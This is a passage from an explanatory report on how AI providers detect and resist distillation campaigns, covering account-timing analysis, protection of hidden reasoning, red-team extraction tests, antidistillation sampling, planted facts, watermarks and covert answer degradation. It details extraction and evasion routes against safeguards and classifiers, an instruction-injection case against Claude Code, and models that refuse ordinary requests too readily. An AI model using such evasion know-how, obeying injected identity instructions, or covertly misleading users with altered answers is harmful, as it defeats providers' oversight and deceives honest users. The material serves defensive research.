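In one live run with 663 unrelated keys, the AUC was 0.97, so about 20 of those keys ranked above the average campaign key. When Khilar took as many keys from the top of the ranking as the pool contained, 72% of them belonged to it. With 100,000 unrelated accounts and the same AUC, about 3,000 would rank above the average campaign account. A large provider therefore needs to narrow the list of candidates before ranking them, for example by using the links described above.

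The results also depend on operators using ordinary software and not adapting. Against a simulated operator who knew the method, expansion was the first signal to fail, with the AUC falling below 0.7. Khilar argues that it is still useful because the documented campaigns relied on default tools. That may be true, but Anthropic's description of load balancing does not show which software DeepSeek used.

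### Searching without a known account

If a campaign never triggers another alarm, the provider has no seed and must search all its accounts for a group with a shared timing pattern. This approach mostly failed in the production trace. Khilar's search did not find the added pool of rotating keys in any of the three hours, although it had easily found such a pool in the live test.

The difficulty is that unrelated accounts also seem to move together now and then, and a larger population offers more such coincidences. Longer observation averages them out. Khilar estimates the time needed as

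*T* ≈ *κ*² × *N* × *τ* / *θ*².

Here *N* is the number of active accounts and *θ* is the strength of the pool's common pattern. *τ* is roughly how long an account's activity at one moment still predicts its later activity, and *κ* corrects for how uneven real traffic is. *κ* was 1.9 in simulations but about 3.2 on the production trace, which makes the search take almost three times as long.

The search did find one real group of 46 accounts that rotated in a fixed order. For this group the formula gives 3.2² × 3,014 × 5.3 / 6.8² ≈ 3,540 seconds, or 59 minutes, and the search found it after 60. Among 100,000 accounts with the same kind of traffic, finding it would take about 33 hours. The pools that Khilar added had a weaker pattern, with a *θ* of about 2.7, and finding them among that many accounts would take more than eight days. By the rough estimate given earlier, accounts in Alibaba's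 spring campaign lasted about six days. A blind search would have been too slow for a campaign with a pattern that weak, unless the provider could limit the search to a small part of its customers.

The evidence that the 46 accounts belonged together is very strong. Each completed between 183 and 191 requests in the hour. If someone had distributed the requests at random, the standard deviation would have been about 14, and the counts would probably have ranged from about 155 to 220. Khilar later found a similar group of 56 accounts by searching only the busier customers. Nobody outside the platform knows who runs either group or why.

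Khilar wrote down 68 predictions before running the experiments, and 52 of them held. Predictions failed more often in the most realistic test, which used two production hours that Khilar had kept aside for the end. There, 10 of 16 held, compared with 42 of 52 elsewhere, and two of those ten were easy to satisfy because they mostly predicted that the search would find nothing. Even so, expansion held up in both hours.

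One of Khilar's failed predictions was that at most 1% of random groups would exceed the alarm threshold set in simulation and cause false alarms. Among the busier accounts in one of the two hours kept for the final test, 4% did. All of the groups above the threshold happened to include members of the real group of 56, though some had only one or two. High scores were also much more common in that hour than in the other, so a provider should set the threshold from its own past traffic.

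### Honest companies with many keys

Timing can show that accounts share machinery, but not what they use it for. The legitimate company in Khilar's tests had an *R* of 0.09 in the live deployment, and the classifier could not distinguish it from a campaign that chose keys at random. The company's accounts were also the easiest pool to expand from a seed, with an AUC of 1.00, so a provider that mistakenly put two of them in a seed would probably find all ten.

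If all the keys belong to one billing customer, the provider already knows they are connected. The harder cases are aggregators, resellers and teams that share credentials across separate accounts. If a blind search finds ten such honest groups for every campaign, only 9% of its alarms are correct. The production trace contained about one group of rotating accounts per hour among a few thousand active accounts, so a large provider could have dozens even if nobody is extracting anything. One group the search found had an innocent explanation, since its 16 accounts had each made exactly 273 requests, every account to a different model, as a program that compares models would.

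Timing analysis also cannot detect a campaign in which each worker uses only its own account, because the logs look the same as those of independent customers running long jobs. Tight limits on each account make this arrangement slow for an extractor who can run only a few workers at once. In Khilar's simulations, such a campaign kept at most 55% to 61% of its speed if it avoided every timing detector. With plenty of workers, it kept more than 80%.

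### The order of an investigation

Since timing cannot establish purpose, the investigation should start from an alarm for extraction. A content filter with few false positives, such as Anthropic's, can provide one. The size-based content monitor described earlier flagged 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts, which is about the size of the seed set needed to find the rest from timing. The seed set should include as few innocent accounts as possible, since the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when half of them were innocent.

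The next step is to expand the seed, using the accounts already flagged to find the rest of the campaign. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and a campaign controls 200 of them, 40 of which the alarm has flagged. Links through email services and sign-up dates narrow the search to 1,000 candidates, including 150 of the 160 missing accounts. If timing ranks these candidates with an AUC of 0.97, about 26 unrelated accounts will rank above the average campaign account, compared with about 3,000 without the links. A team of reviewers can check a list of that length. The times are already in the provider's logs, so the provider can expand the seed without delay if the accounts have been active for 20 minutes.

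A provider can also test suspected accounts with an experiment. For every request, it secretly tosses a coin and, on heads, delays the last part of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the worker that receives the answer then sends its next request through another account, that request also arrives late, but only after heads. The timing of unrelated customers' requests does not depend on the tosses. To measure the strength of the evidence, the provider reshuffles the record of heads and tails 1,999 times. If no reshuffle produces as large an effect as the real record, the probability of such a result by chance is 1 in 2,000.

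In the live tests, this experiment linked separate halves of several pools at that level and linked none of the groups of simulated ordinary users. It delayed answers by 76 milliseconds on average. It fails if the client software pauses irregularly between requests. The honest company also reacts to it in the same way as a campaign.

A human reviewer then has to decide what the group is doing. They can look at what the accounts ask for, whether a known business operates them, and whether they belong to a reseller with many separate customers.

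A large campaign keeps collecting data while reviewers examine the suspected accounts. At Alibaba's alleged peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each hour of review would let through up to 125,000 more. Temporarily capping the suspected accounts' usage would reduce that number.

When the provider acts, it should deal with the whole group at once. Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation before taking comprehensive action, rather than simply banning them one by one. Banning only the 40 accounts in the example would warn the operator, who would still have the other 160. If a group uses its accounts in a fixed order, the provider can also work out that order from timing, which may show which accounts the traffic will move to next.

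If an account remains doubtful, a provider can check the user's identity again instead of banning the account immediately. Anthropic can require this when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. The new check may work better on bought accounts than the one at sign-up did, because the buyer would have to find the person who opened the account. The recruit whom Cheng interviewed dealt with the brokers only by text and never learned who would use her account.

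## Keeping the model's hidden reasoning from being extracted

Providers will not find every colluding account, so they also try to limit what any account can get out of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both concentrated on protecting the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The Tribune reports that Anthropic calls this reasoning the "most valuable kind of data" for distillers.

### Why extractors want the reasoning

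Suppose a model works through a hard problem in 5,000 words and then gives a 100-word answer. Training a student model on the reasoning as well as the answer gives it about 50 times as much text to learn from, and lets it learn to reach the solution in small steps instead of one large one. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues explain in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that such a student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer.

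The accused companies all seem to value reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's campaign collected coding and agentic skills from Claude, then later turned to extracting and reconstructing its reasoning traces. The NSA, CISA and FBI list reasoning extraction as one of the campaigns' advanced tactics.

In an internal study published on 20 November 2026, OpenAI tried to measure how much the reasoning adds. Every training run started from the same pretrained student model, and the teacher's work consisted of coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One version of the student learned from the visible answers, summaries and tool use, while the other had the teacher's exact reasoning.

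The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning, in which the student imitates the teacher's text. After it, the student with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI then gave the students further reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student with the exact reasoning then stayed ahead only when the students could use the largest amount of computing power tested to answer, and that the other student did better with smaller amounts. Asianet Newsable mentions the advantage with more computing power but not the reversal with less, which makes the finding look more consistent than it was.

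A possible explanation is that a student trained on full traces learns to think at length, which helps when it has plenty of computing power and hurts when it has to stop early. Reinforcement learning also lets the student that never saw the full traces develop its own methods, which may partly make up for what it missed. OpenAI concluded only that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills.

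That conclusion is reasonable, and the mixed result is less reassuring for security than for business. The exact reasoning gave no advantage at low budgets, which matter most to a company that needs cheap answers for millions of people. It did help at the maximum budget, which someone looking for a single flaw in a bank's software can afford.

The study also gives little evidence about the effect of the summaries, because the comparison student learned from them too. To decide whether to stop showing summaries, a provider would need a third student trained only on answers and tool use.

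### Summaries and encrypted blocks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer fully disclose their models' reasoning, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. If a model's reasoning includes several pages of algebra, for example, customers might see a two-sentence summary of how the model tried one method, found a mistake and switched to another.

The model needs the full text of its reasoning again when the conversation continues. A coding agent, for example, might write 3,000 words of reasoning about why a program crashes and then ask to run a test. When the result comes back, the model needs its earlier reasoning about the possible cause. According to Tom's Hardware, the customer's software sends that reasoning back in an encrypted block, so the provider doesn't have to store it.

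The provider decrypts the block for the model, so secrecy depends on the model's behaviour as well as on the encryption key. In August 2026 independent researchers disclosed that blocks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could be reused outside their original context to expose the reasoning, and the providers changed their systems. OpenAI says the operators of the July campaign against its models did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

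Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages customers. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for these tokens and need them to trace what an autonomous agent is doing. O'Shei concedes that reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong.

A serious objection to hiding reasoning at all is that a summary may leave out the one odd step that would have worried an engineer. The objection is weaker against the newer defences, because they mostly close ways around a policy that already existed. Customers can still see an agent's tool calls and require approval before it deletes anything, but these safeguards warn them only when the agent is about to act.

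### Tying reasoning to its context

Several of the new defences limit where a block of reasoning will work. In GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November, reasoning works only in the conversation that produced it. If a customer changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it.

Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter version. The API checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. Developers can instead have the API drop the affected blocks, and the model continues without them.

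A provider can run such a check without storing the conversation. One way is to calculate a fingerprint of everything that came before the reasoning,

*h* = *H*(system prompt, tools, messages),

and seal *h* inside the encrypted block. *H* is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number that changes if even one character does. When the block returns, the provider calculates the fingerprint again and compares the two.

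The check stops extractors who alter a conversation, which Anthropic calls a common technique in distillation campaigns, but it also blocks harmless edits. Long agent sessions outgrow the amount of text a model can read, so many programs replace the oldest messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic thinks compaction is the most likely reason developers would have to change their software. Programs that insert reminders or switch tools partway through a session may also need changes. Even updating the current time in a system prompt between turns would cause the check to fail.

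Anthropic offers its own compaction and a way to change tools without editing earlier turns, both still in beta. Leaving the history unedited also lets the API reuse more of its earlier computation, which makes responses faster and cheaper.

Dropping the blocks is an easy fix, but it can be expensive. Suppose an agent sends 2,000 requests a day and rewrites its history before each one. If the model needs 1,000 extra tokens each time to recover its reasoning, and a million tokens cost $20, the developer pays another $40 a day. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap.

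The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation from them. This spares established customers a sudden change but makes older accounts more valuable to extractors who can buy or steal them. A provider that phases in a defence by account age should watch for exempt accounts whose behaviour suddenly changes.

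On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic also allows only the account that created a reasoning block, or one linked to it, to have the model read that block. A fast ban therefore now prevents an extractor from using saved blocks through a new account, as well as cutting off future access.

This rule also protects honest customers. Developers often share transcripts when they ask for help, and an encrypted block may contain private information that they cannot see. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI closed a related gap that let someone who already had another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents.

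When a reasoning block comes from an unlinked account, Anthropic drops it without an error, and the next answer may be slower and use more tokens. People who switch accounts during a Claude Code session will notice this. Accounts in the same parent organisation are linked automatically, but a business that moves a conversation from one cloud platform to another during an outage may lose the reasoning if its accounts on the two platforms aren't linked.

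OpenAI prevents its older models, which have weaker protections, from reading the reasoning of GPT-6.2, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. Anthropic similarly restricts the transfer of sessions from its advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Without such restrictions, extractors could get a new model's reasoning through any less protected model that can read it. Zhipu's alleged move from Claude Fable to an older Claude model suggests that extractors look for weaker safeguards.

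Some honest developers use a strong model for planning and a cheap one for routine steps. Under this rule, the cheap model receives the visible conversation but not the strong model's reasoning. Developers can make up for this by asking the strong model to include its plan in the answer, which uses some extra tokens.

None of these limits protects the reasoning behind the answer a model is currently writing, because the history is unaltered, the account is the right one and no other model is involved.

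### Refusals, filters and held streams

To protect the current reasoning, OpenAI trains its models on extraction attempts so that they learn to recognise and refuse them. The models should still explain their answers to ordinary users. If a pupil asks why a braking car travels 50 metres, the model can write a new explanation without repeating its hidden text.

Extraction attempts are hard to distinguish from legitimate requests, because an auditor who wants every step of a tax calculation may word the request much as an extractor would. A model that refuses too readily is of little use to auditors and teachers. Protecting the hidden text also doesn't stop extractors from asking the model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic said in February that it had built detectors for such requests.

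Such detectors are classifiers, separate models that sort text into categories. An input classifier checks the request and can stop it before the model writes anything. An output classifier checks what the model writes and can catch a leak even if the request looked innocent. O’Shei notes that OpenAI's output classifiers also check what the model sends to tools, because the customer's software receives that text too. This check might mistakenly flag an agent that writes long working notes to a file.

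Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier. A common reason for this design is that a cheap first stage can read everything and pass only suspicious requests to a slower, more accurate second one. Suppose the first stage flags 2% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirms 4% of those. The combined false-positive rate is then

0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 0.08%,

and the slow stage reads only a small part of the traffic. The drawback is that an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the two together catch about 90%.

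KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that internal and external teams tested the filters and that Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses they found. Anthropic says the false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

Classifiers also use computing power. In 2025 Anthropic tested an earlier set, meant to block jailbreaks about chemical, biological and similar weapons. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*. The cost of the new filters may be quite different, but a provider should expect some added cost on every request, including the great majority unrelated to extraction.

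Output checks are harder when the provider streams an answer, sending each word as the model writes it. A classifier that waits for the complete answer would find a leak only after the customer had received it. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has therefore added checks that hold back streamed text if it might expose reasoning.

This makes honest users wait. If a model generates 50 tokens a second and the classifier needs 100 tokens at a time, the text appears two seconds late. That hardly matters in a long report but would be awkward in a spoken conversation. A provider can shorten the delay by classifying smaller pieces, but a short piece gives the classifier less evidence and probably leads to more mistakes.

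### OpenAI's attack tests

OpenAI tested its new safeguards with adaptive red-teaming, in which attackers change their approach in response to the defence. The attackers were six AI models that could see only what a customer sees, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI pooled their results. In one test they tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, and in another they tried to extract the reasoning behind the current one.

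The table shows what each success rate would mean over a million attempts. Its last column applies the formula given earlier, *N* × *q* / *s*, to an extractor who wants 100,000 traces and faces a 1% risk of a ban on each attempt. The target and the risk are invented for illustration.

| Reasoning from | Model | Success rate | Successes in a million attempts | Accounts used for 100,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
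| An earlier request | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | 54.0% | 540,000 | About 1,900 |
| An earlier request | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.2% | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| The current request | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | 22.9% | 229,000 | About 4,400 |
| The current request | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.9% | 9,000 | About 111,000 |

The success rate for extracting earlier reasoning fell 270-fold, and the rate for current reasoning fell about 25-fold. However, an extractor who wants traces of either kind would naturally choose the easier target. On GPT-6 Astra that was earlier reasoning, at 54.0%, and on GPT-6.2 Astra it is current reasoning, at 0.9%. For that extractor, the success rate has fallen 60-fold.

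A provider can prevent a model from reading old reasoning in a context where it doesn't belong, but the model needs its current reasoning to answer. Protecting current reasoning therefore depends on refusals and classifiers, which sometimes make mistakes.

Two thousand successes in a million attempts is a small but not negligible yield. Khilar's small student model improved noticeably after 3,000 ordinary exchanges on school mathematics, although a company that wants to improve a leading model would need far more. If all of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges were extraction attempts, a success rate of 0.2% would produce about 300,000 traces. There would also be more than 150 million failed attempts, each of which the provider could use to find the accounts.

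These calculations assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is unlikely in real attacks. The unnamed company mentioned earlier sent Claude 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. At an average success rate of 0.2%, 24 of those requests would succeed. If they succeeded by luck, repeating them would work about once in 500 tries. But if the techniques were good, repeating them might work most of the time, and a million attempts could yield hundreds of thousands of traces. The low average is therefore reassuring only if the provider also finds and blocks the techniques that work before anyone uses them at scale.

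Pooling the results can also hide one attacker that succeeds far more often than the rest. If the six attackers made equal numbers of attempts, and five never succeeded while the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time, the average would still be 0.2%. A real extractor would use something like the sixth attacker. A defender therefore learns more from the best attacker's rate, and from the number of tries each attacker had, than from the average.

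The measured rate also depends on what counts as a success. A test that counts any leaked sentence will give a higher rate than one that requires the whole trace, and only the whole trace is much use for training a student model. A system can also achieve a low rate by refusing every request, so the 0.2% figure is most informative alongside the share of legitimate requests that the same safeguards block.

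The comparison is between a new model with new safeguards and an older model with its original ones, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from discarding reasoning after edits, how much from training and how much from classifiers. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI is adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. Repeating the test there would show what those safeguards achieve without a new model.

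Libon and colleagues argue that a defence against distillation can be judged only against a stated attacker. They describe the attacker by how many requests it can make, how many different questions it has and which API features it can use, and warn that changing a single feature may defeat a defence. This matters for models hosted by OpenAI's partners, because customers reach them through another company's system. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI said in September it still had to make sure partner-hosted models had the same protections as its own products. Until that work is complete, a rate measured on OpenAI's own platform may not hold on a partner's. Anthropic's check on altered conversations already covers accounts on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

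### Anthropic's count of extracted reasoning

According to The Straits Times, Anthropic reported in October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, which is equivalent to a 90% to 99% reduction. Anthropic presents this as early evidence, and KultureGeek points out that the company counted the tokens on its own platform.

OpenAI's percentages are success rates per attempt in a test that OpenAI designed. Anthropic's figure is a change in the total taken by real extractors. The total depends on three quantities:

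tokens extracted = attempts × success rate × tokens per success.

OpenAI's test measures the second of these factors, the success rate. Anthropic's total can fall when any of them falls. If bans and charges for blocked requests halve the number of attempts, and filters cut the success rate to a fifth of its earlier level, the total drops by 90%. It also drops by 90% if the filters achieve nothing but nine-tenths of the extractors leave for another provider. If OpenAI cut its success rate 60-fold and extractors responded with ten times as many attempts, the total would fall only sixfold.

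OpenAI's 0.2% and Anthropic's 1% to 10% measure different things, so the smaller figure does not show that OpenAI's defences are better. OpenAI's figure is the share of attempts that succeed, while Anthropic's is the amount of extraction that remains, as a share of what extractors used to take. The companies also started from different points, and Anthropic may have had effective defences before it began to count.

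Anthropic's measure records what happened with real extractors, including those whose methods no tester had thought of, but it counts only the extraction that Anthropic detects. Suppose that extractors used to take a billion tokens a month, of which Anthropic detected 900 million. After the new defences it detects 9 million, but extractors take another 50 million by a new method it doesn't detect. Anthropic would report a fall of 99%, while the true fall would be from 1 billion to 59 million, or 94%. OpenAI's test avoids this problem because OpenAI knows about every attack its own models make.

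Anthropic also describes its filters as about as robust as those that keep Claude from helping to build biological weapons. This shows how seriously the company takes the problem, but it is not a success rate that can be compared with OpenAI's. Clubic adds that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

The range of 90% to 99% is wide in practice. A campaign that once collected a million traces would still get 100,000 after a 90% reduction, but 10,000 after a 99% reduction. The count covers only reasoning, so it would exclude any ordinary Claude answers that an extractor kept collecting after giving up on the traces.

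## Making copied answers less useful or easier to trace

Extractors can still collect ordinary answers, so researchers have looked for ways to make those answers less useful for training, or to mark them so that a provider can later recognise a model trained on them.

### Choosing words that teach badly

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) shifts the probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student model trained on them. The provider can't know which student the extractor will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in.

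The provider first finds the direction *g* in which small changes to the proxy's weights *θ* would most increase its errors on a set of test problems. It then keeps two copies of the proxy, the original and a slightly worse one with weights *θ* + *εg*, and compares them for each possible next token *x*:

Δ(*x*) = [log *p*(*x*; *θ* + *εg*) − log *p*(*x*; *θ*)] / *ε*.

If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, Δ is positive, and training on that token would push the proxy in the harmful direction. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

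exp[log *p*(*x*; teacher) / *τ* + *λ*Δ(*x*)],

where *τ* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and *λ* is the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%, with *τ* = 1. If Δ is −1 for the first word and +1 for the second, and *λ* is 0.3, their weights become 0.6 × *e*^−0.3 ≈ 0.44 and 0.4 × *e*^0.3 ≈ 0.54. The second word's share rises from 40% to 55%. A word that starts with almost no probability stays rare, which helps keep the text sensible.

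On school mathematics problems, a student trained on answers altered by antidistillation sampling did worse than before training, while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. Raising the temperature harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. But according to Libon and colleagues, antidistillation sampling still lowers the teacher's accuracy by 20% while lowering the student's by about 40%, and few customers would accept that loss in the teacher.

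The student's loss also shrank when Libon and colleagues allowed for more requests and ordinary data preparation, and it almost vanished against the strongest extractor they tried. Extra requests are a realistic assumption because worse answers make honest customers ask again too.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier tests stopped too soon, since a capable developer would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. They trained students with 500 million weights on answers altered at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Immediately after distillation, the altered answers limited the students' performance. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings almost matched one trained on unaltered answers, and they beat a student that had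 received reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but it made the teacher so much worse that nobody would pay to use it.

A likely reason is that distillation and reinforcement learning improve different things. In the same study, distillation widened the range of problems a student model could solve in at least one of many attempts, and reinforcement learning then helped it succeed on the first attempt. Altered answers may lower first-attempt accuracy but preserve much of that wider range. Although the experiments covered only small models and mathematics, a provider that measures a defence straight after distillation will probably overestimate its effectiveness.

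### Sharing random numbers across accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) changes only the random numbers that determine which token the model picks, not the token probabilities. These numbers come from a seed, so the same request with the same seed produces the same answer.

The provider sorts requests into groups by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. If a request is the account's *n*-th in group *i*, its seed is

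*s* = *F*(*i*, *n*),

where *F* is a secret function that gives every pair of numbers a different seed. Suppose 50 accounts each ask for the first time how far a braking car travels. All 50 requests get the same seed. If the wording is identical, the extractor receives one solution 50 times instead of 50 varied ones, and a student learns less from the copies. A single account never gets the same seed twice, so its answers are as accurate and varied as they would be without the defence. The provider also doesn't need to work out which accounts collude.

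Diao and colleagues use learning theory to estimate the effect. If *K* accounts send *T* requests each, the gap between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). With shared seeds and requests from only *N* groups, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*NT*), and differences between requests in the same group add a further error. For 5,000 accounts and 50 groups, the main part of the gap would be √(5,000/50) = 10 times as large. The formulas are upper bounds, so the factor of 10 is only a rough guide. The advantage disappears when there are as many groups as accounts.

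In the language experiments, a large Qwen model answered ten versions of each question. Versions in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time, to imitate a provider that sorts requests imperfectly.

| Test and student | Before training | After ordinary answers | After shared seeds | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
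| School mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| Harder mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| Harder mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

Every student still gained a good deal. In a test with image generators, the effect depended heavily on how closely the accounts' random numbers matched. Diao and colleagues scored how far the student's images were from real ones, with lower scores being better. The score rose only from 8.5 to 9.2 when all accounts shared 70% of their randomness and the provider sorted 70% of requests correctly. It rose to 21.1 when both figures were 90%, and to 29.8 when both were 100%.

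The language experiments favour the defence, because asking everything in ten versions creates many matching requests. A campaign covering many subjects would create fewer, as would a relay whose users ask their own questions. Usage caps should strengthen the method, because an extractor whose accounts share seeds can get more variety only by sending more requests from each account.

"Lossless" applies only to what a user sees from one account, and some honest people would notice a difference. Two pupils who send the same essay question from their own accounts could receive the same essay, word for word. Researchers who test a model from many accounts would see less variety than the model really produces, so Diao and colleagues suggest giving them separate access without shared seeds.

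### Planting true but useless facts

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, try to waste the extractor's requests. Some extraction programs choose their next questions from terms in earlier answers. For each subject, they prepared 1,500 topics whose content is factually correct but nearly useless for modern work, such as the old medical theory of the four humours, and linked each topic to three others. A detector scores every session by the length, wording and number of its requests. Once the score passes a threshold, the provider adds to each answer a sentence mentioning one of these topics. A program that asks about that topic gets an answer that leads to three more topics.

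With GPT-4.1 as the teacher and a budget of 500 requests, the student's average agreement with the teacher on medical, financial and legal questions fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. In a medical test with 200 requests, about 90% of the requests sent after detection were on planted topics.

The detector flagged none of 8,242 honest questions, so it probably wrongly flags fewer than 3 in 8,242 similar questions, or 0.04%. But these questions came from benchmarks, not real customers' conversations. Among heavy legitimate users, the 95th-percentile score was as high as 0.57, just below the threshold of 0.6.

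A false alarm can mislead an ordinary user, because the sentence that introduces the planted facts may be false even though the facts are true. One template describes the planted topic as similar to the mechanism under discussion, although the program picks the topic for its links to other planted topics and not for its relevance. Someone who asks how an antibiotic works could read that it resembles the theory of humours.

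The method also doesn't suit the large campaigns that providers have reported. The detector judges each session separately. When Dai and Dong spread the 500 medical requests over 20 sessions, the loss of agreement shrank from 8.2 points to 1.1, which could be due to chance. A program that works through a fixed list of questions ignores the planted topics and loses almost nothing. Dai and Dong estimate that 1,500 topics can absorb about 1,500 requests, and Alibaba's campaign allegedly sent that many every 45 seconds at its peak.

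Anthropic may have planted a different kind of material, descriptions of invented tools. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which showed that the API secretly added these descriptions to some sessions. A student model trained on such sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist, but no one has published a measurement of the effect.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

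A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green" list of candidates for the next token, perhaps half of the vocabulary. The teacher model slightly raises the probability of every green token. The list keeps changing, so readers notice nothing odd, but someone with the key will find more green tokens than chance would produce. A student model trained on the text learns a weaker version of the same bias.

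Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, make the bias easier to pick up. They adapt the proxy from antidistillation sampling, but they use it to mark the student without trying to harm it. If the proxy gives a token the probability *q*, and all green tokens together the probability *G*, the teacher adjusts that token's score in proportion to

*q* × (1 − *G*) if the token is green, and −*q* × *G* if it is not.

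With *G* at 0.5, a green token with a probability of 20% gets a boost of 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.0005. The boost therefore goes mainly to tokens that a student is likely to learn, and the teacher rarely produces a strange word as a result.

### Testing a suspect model

To test a suspect model, the teacher's owner gives it *n* pieces of text and measures how probable a green token is after each. If the suspect's weights are public, the owner can calculate this probability exactly. Otherwise, the owner has the suspect write one token after each text and counts the green ones.

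A model that never learned from marked text has no connection with the secret key, so its average should be close to *γ*, the green share of the vocabulary. If the average is *g*, and *g* is higher than *γ*, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is no more than

*p* = exp[−2*n*(*g* − *γ*)²].

Suppose *γ* is 0.5 and the suspect averages 0.52. With 1,000 texts, *p* is exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45, which is no evidence. With 10,000 texts, *p* is exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000. The owner needs ln(1,000,000) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 17,300 texts to bring *p* down to one in a million.

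The tester can therefore choose the false-positive rate. A threshold of 1% would wrongly implicate up to two of 200 innocent models on average, while one in a million would almost certainly implicate none. The formula doesn't give the rate of missed cases, which depends on the strength of the watermark, the share of marked text in the training data and what the developer did to that text. Javaheri and colleagues point out that rephrasing the text often breaks such patterns, so a negative result doesn't rule out copying.

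Xu and colleagues compared their fingerprint with the ordinary watermark on school mathematics, using settings that left the teacher model equally accurate. The ordinary watermark produced a *p*-value of 0.09 and the fingerprint produced 0.01. Neither would justify a public accusation. But if the bias stays the same, testing three times as many texts cubes the *p*-value, turning 0.01 into 1 in a million and 0.09 into about 1 in 1,400.

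A positive test shows that the student learned from marked text, but not who collected it. A provider could narrow this down by using a separate key for a group of suspected accounts, because a student that carries that key's pattern must have learned from answers sent to those accounts.

A model that calls itself by a rival's name, as Kimi K3 did with Claude, provides much weaker evidence of copying than a watermark does. A tester with the watermark's secret key knows how often a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked answers would produce green tokens. Testers have no such baseline for names, because a model can also pick up Claude's name from the many web pages in which Claude introduces itself. Suppose 90% of models distilled from Claude sometimes used its name, but so did 30% of other recent models. Use of the name would then be three times as likely after distillation, and would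 raise a 50% probability of distillation to only 75%. These percentages are invented, and with others the same observation could be almost no evidence.

Instructions can also affect the name a model gives for itself. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax inserted instructions to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. A model trained on another model's answers may still give the right name, because its developer can edit names in the training data.

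### Altering answers in secret

Altering answers is one of the immediate steps the three agencies want American AI companies to take. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they suggest that providers give suspected distillers shallower reasoning, an inconsistent style, or correct information reached by a different route. Providers can also move suspects to a weaker model without telling them. When distillation is confirmed, the agencies support secretly altering answers. Hsiao (2026) writes in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that these secret changes are for "high-confidence" malicious requests, although the advisory's own summary recommends subtle changes for suspected ones.

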